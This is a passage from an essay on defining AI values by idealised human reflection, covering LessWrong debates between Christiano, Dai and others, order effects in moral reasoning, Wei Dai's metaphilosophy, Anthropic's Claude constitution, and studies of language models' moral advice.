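Much could go wrong before the better judgement is reached. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter imagined a kidnapper who locks someone in a box for life to make them answer a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite, and an accurate model of the prisoner would reproduce either failure.

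Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making pleasant surroundings and creating a community to work with. But that person's early choices could then influence everything the community later concluded. The commenter also thought H might create an attractive companion and put the question off indefinitely. Another commenter doubted that one person could organise a whole society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values from drifting, including her own. Christiano noted that a person in T would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical, which might change her views on whether hypothetical people matter.

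The AI might also be unable to estimate H's conclusions. One commenter imagined replacing the brain records in the definition with a code so secure that only an impossibly long search could recover them. The definition would still specify the same person and conclusions, but an AI that couldn't break the code could learn nothing from it about torture. Christiano hoped the AI would realise it could learn about H by watching people or asking them. That is plausible for torture, because people already know what they think about it, but asking them about forgotten pain would only give the AI the same disagreement it began with.

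Someone else objected that researchers might as well try to solve the problem themselves, and compared the plan to building a city on the moon so that people there could work on global warming. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI would only have to guess what the city's inhabitants would decide, without building the city.

### Is there anything to find?

This design assumes that longer reflection leads to a particular answer. The reader who compared people to pebblesorters thought it does, because he believed moral reasoning approximates something definite. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* gives a simple example. If three people find a pie and nothing distinguishes their claims, the fair division is a third each, and anyone can describe that as a mathematical procedure.

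Dai doubted that this would extend to pain and the self. He objected to defining morality by the opinions people end up with after hearing the arguments, which he took to be Yudkowsky's definition. The reader agreed that this would be a mistake and gave the example of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which no one has proved or refuted. People given random arguments about it might well converge on the wrong answer, but they would still be talking about something definite, and a clever observer could work out what mathematicians mean by the conjecture without polling them. The reader inferred that something similar is possible for morality because people agree on many moral questions and have made moral progress.

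Dai asked which questions he meant, and pointed to another forum member's draft arguing against moral progress. He still wanted evidence for his two conditions, that the order of the arguments doesn't matter and that there are no close rivals. He noted that even mathematics doesn't always meet the second condition, since set theorists still disagree about what they are reasoning about.

Agreement is weak evidence on either point. People may agree about theft because every society that lasts needs a rule against it, and such a rule gives no guidance on how to extend "pain" to new cases. Moral progress is better evidence if it exists, but people identify it by their present standards, much as they use those standards to judge the effects of contraception.

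Dai took the argument further in *Morality Isn't Logical*, posted later the same month. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that someone will prove the opposite. Moral arguments have no such guarantee, so for all we know, someone thinking about fairness is on a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

One commenter answered that early mathematics looked much the same. The Pythagoreans had no careful definition of number, probably gave different answers depending on the wording of the question, and quarreled over irrational numbers. Euclid was still able to make their concepts precise. On this view, today's moral thinkers are like the Pythagoreans, and their confusion doesn't show that the subject is hopeless.

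Dai claimed only that people don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and may turn out to be unable to. Decision theory is also unsettled, but its researchers can expect the right answer to be fairly simple, which guides their search. If human values are complicated, people studying morality have no such guide. The Pythagorean comparison is a good reply to despair, but it gives no reason to expect that someone will systematize morality as Euclid did geometry, or that only one such system will emerge.

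### Two arguments in two orders

The danger that Dai describes is easy to construct. Maria starts out 50% confident that forgotten pain counts. One argument says that a torturer who wipes his victim's memory is still a torturer. The other says that patients who groaned under sedation and remember nothing rarely mind afterwards. Suppose each argument moves her halfway from her current view towards its own conclusion:

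| Order of the arguments | Confidence after the first | Confidence after both |
|---|---|---|
| Torturer, then patients | 75% | 37.5% |
| Patients, then torturer | 25% | 62.5% |

She hears the same two arguments either way, but in one order she ends up thinking that forgotten pain probably doesn't count, and in the other that it probably does. Even if she goes back and forth between them for a million years, her confidence ends up swinging between two thirds, just after she has thought about the torturer, and one third, just after she has thought about the patients, so her conclusion depends on when she stops.

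A reasoner who treated the arguments as independent evidence wouldn't have this problem. If one argument triples the odds that forgotten pain counts and the other halves them, a reasoner who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 2, whichever argument comes first.

Nobody reasons as mechanically as Maria does here, but the order in which real people consider cases does affect their judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that people judge it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five if they have just considered pushing a man into its path. Professional philosophers showed the effect too, and the order influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In 2015 the same researchers found that the effect was no smaller among philosophers who were made to pause and consider other versions of the case, or among those who claimed expertise on the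 issue.

H would have more time than the short pause allowed. It could also learn about order effects and correct for them, perhaps by running many copies of itself through the arguments in different orders. This would be very useful when the copies agreed, as they presumably would that torture for fun is wrong. But if they disagreed, someone would have to decide which orders and moods to trust.

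This leads to an old difficulty for any theory that defines value by ideal reflection. If the ideal thinker already needs moral knowledge to qualify as ideal, the definition is circular. If she needs only ordinary facts and good logic, one can still ask whether she will want the right things. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they themselves wish, but their wishes about extrapolation may also depend on order.

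### How anyone solves a philosophical problem

Dai's later work is about metaphilosophy, the study of how people solve philosophical problems. If researchers understood philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical proof, they could teach it to an AI without first finding out what pain or the self is, and they could recognise when the AI was reasoning badly.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggested that philosophy might be what people use for questions they have no established method for answering. Philosophy takes centuries, but it sometimes works on questions unlike any that people have faced before. This brings him somewhat closer to de Blanc than he was in 2012. People may have a general ability after all, though nobody can describe it well enough to copy.

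Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asked why almost nobody else was working on the subject while AI advanced so quickly. In 2024 he compared the philosophy that future AI systems might produce to the badly drawn hands in AI-generated pictures. Developers have had more success with hands since then, surely helped by the fact that anyone can spot a wrong number of fingers, but it's much harder to spot the flaws in a bad argument about pain.

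His November 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* adds an argument about timing. Some dangers are legible, meaning that company leaders and politicians can understand them and will hold back a system until someone has dealt with them. If researchers solve only these, companies will release powerful systems sooner, while the philosophical problems that leaders don't recognise remain. Work on legible dangers could then do more harm than good. The argument assumes that leaders hold back when they see a danger, and if they don't, solving the legible problems is still worthwhile.

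Dai has therefore supported slowing or pausing AI development, to give people time to understand philosophy better or become better at it. In a discussion on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, one participant thought it misleading to ask whether such a field must be fully solved, because what matters is whether people make a particular kind of progress before a deadline. Another wanted to ban artificial general intelligence for at least a very long time, and thought there might plausibly never be a good time to build an AI more capable than people.

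Extra time would let people correct mistakes and notice arguments they had missed. But they would still hear arguments in only one of many possible orders, which could affect their conclusions. Dai has worried that people's moral views depend heavily on how they compete for status, which may lead some people to want their views frozen. A century's delay would help much less if people spent it that way.

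### What Anthropic's constitution leaves open

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values it wants its models to have. The document uses words such as "good" and "ethical" without defining them. Anthropic intends them to have their ordinary meaning, with whatever status the true theory of ethics gives them. If these words ordinarily refer to an objective truth, or to some consensus that people are drawn towards, they refer to the same thing in the constitution.

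This is how someone in 1750 could talk about H2O by saying "water". It works if there is one thing to refer to, and the constitution acknowledges that there may not be, since ethics could be indeterminate, vary with culture or rest on confusion. The constitution leaves the question open. Anthropic hopes to help civilisation reach a better position to deal with such questions, and to avoid irrecoverable bets before then.

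In practice, Anthropic has chosen a loose form of the third design, without an H or a T. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but under the constitution it should act conventionally by default, and treat a serious conflict with values that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. If Claude were Maria's doctor, it would presumably use the anaesthetic, even if it had heard a clever argument for the other drug. This default helps keep Claude from acting on an argument merely because it is the latest one it has heard, but it also means that Claude would be slow to act on a correct argument that most people hadn't yet accepted.

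On death and continuity, by contrast, Anthropic asks Claude in the constitution not to assume that human concepts fit, and to explore what memory and continuity mean for something like itself. It adds that applying concepts such as death or consent to Claude requires some view of what its "self" is, and that Claude may benefit from holding the usual idea of a self lightly, as some human traditions recommend. This partly addresses Kulveit's worry that people are teaching AI systems a human self that doesn't fit them. But a model trained on the document may repeat its suggestions about the self without having discovered anything, and the Tibetan monastics show that such statements can reveal little about what someone would do.

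### AI systems as philosophers

If designers leave hard questions for later, AI systems will probably do much of the thinking. There is some evidence on how well they do this, but it comes mostly from models that have since been replaced.

People often like the results. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated a language model's advice on 50 moral dilemmas slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to people who haven't solved the dilemmas themselves. They are encouraging for everyday problems but close to useless for questions like the one about forgotten pain, because a persuasive wrong answer would also score well.

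Tests of stability are more worrying. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to several language models, and reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could reverse when only the wording had changed. People showed no such bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers suspected that these biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, developers may be able to fix them.

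*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests models' reasoning on 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts listed more than 23,000 points that good answers should include or avoid. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. So designers can't assume that an AI that is good at mathematical proofs will be equally good at deciding which concept of pain to use. The test shows whether an AI considered what experts think is relevant, but not whether it weighed those points correctly, which experts may disagree about.

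Researchers could test Dai's two conditions more directly. They could give a model ten arguments about forgotten pain in many different orders, starting afresh each time. A few thousand of the 3,628,800 possible orders, chosen at random, would show whether the model's conclusion depends on the order. To look for close rivals, they could repeat the test with models from different developers. If all the models reached the same conclusion in nearly every order, the pebblesorter comparison would look much better than it did in 2012, unless the models had learned the same opinion from the same books. Training models on the writings of different centuries or cultures would help to rule that out, if enough of those writings survive.
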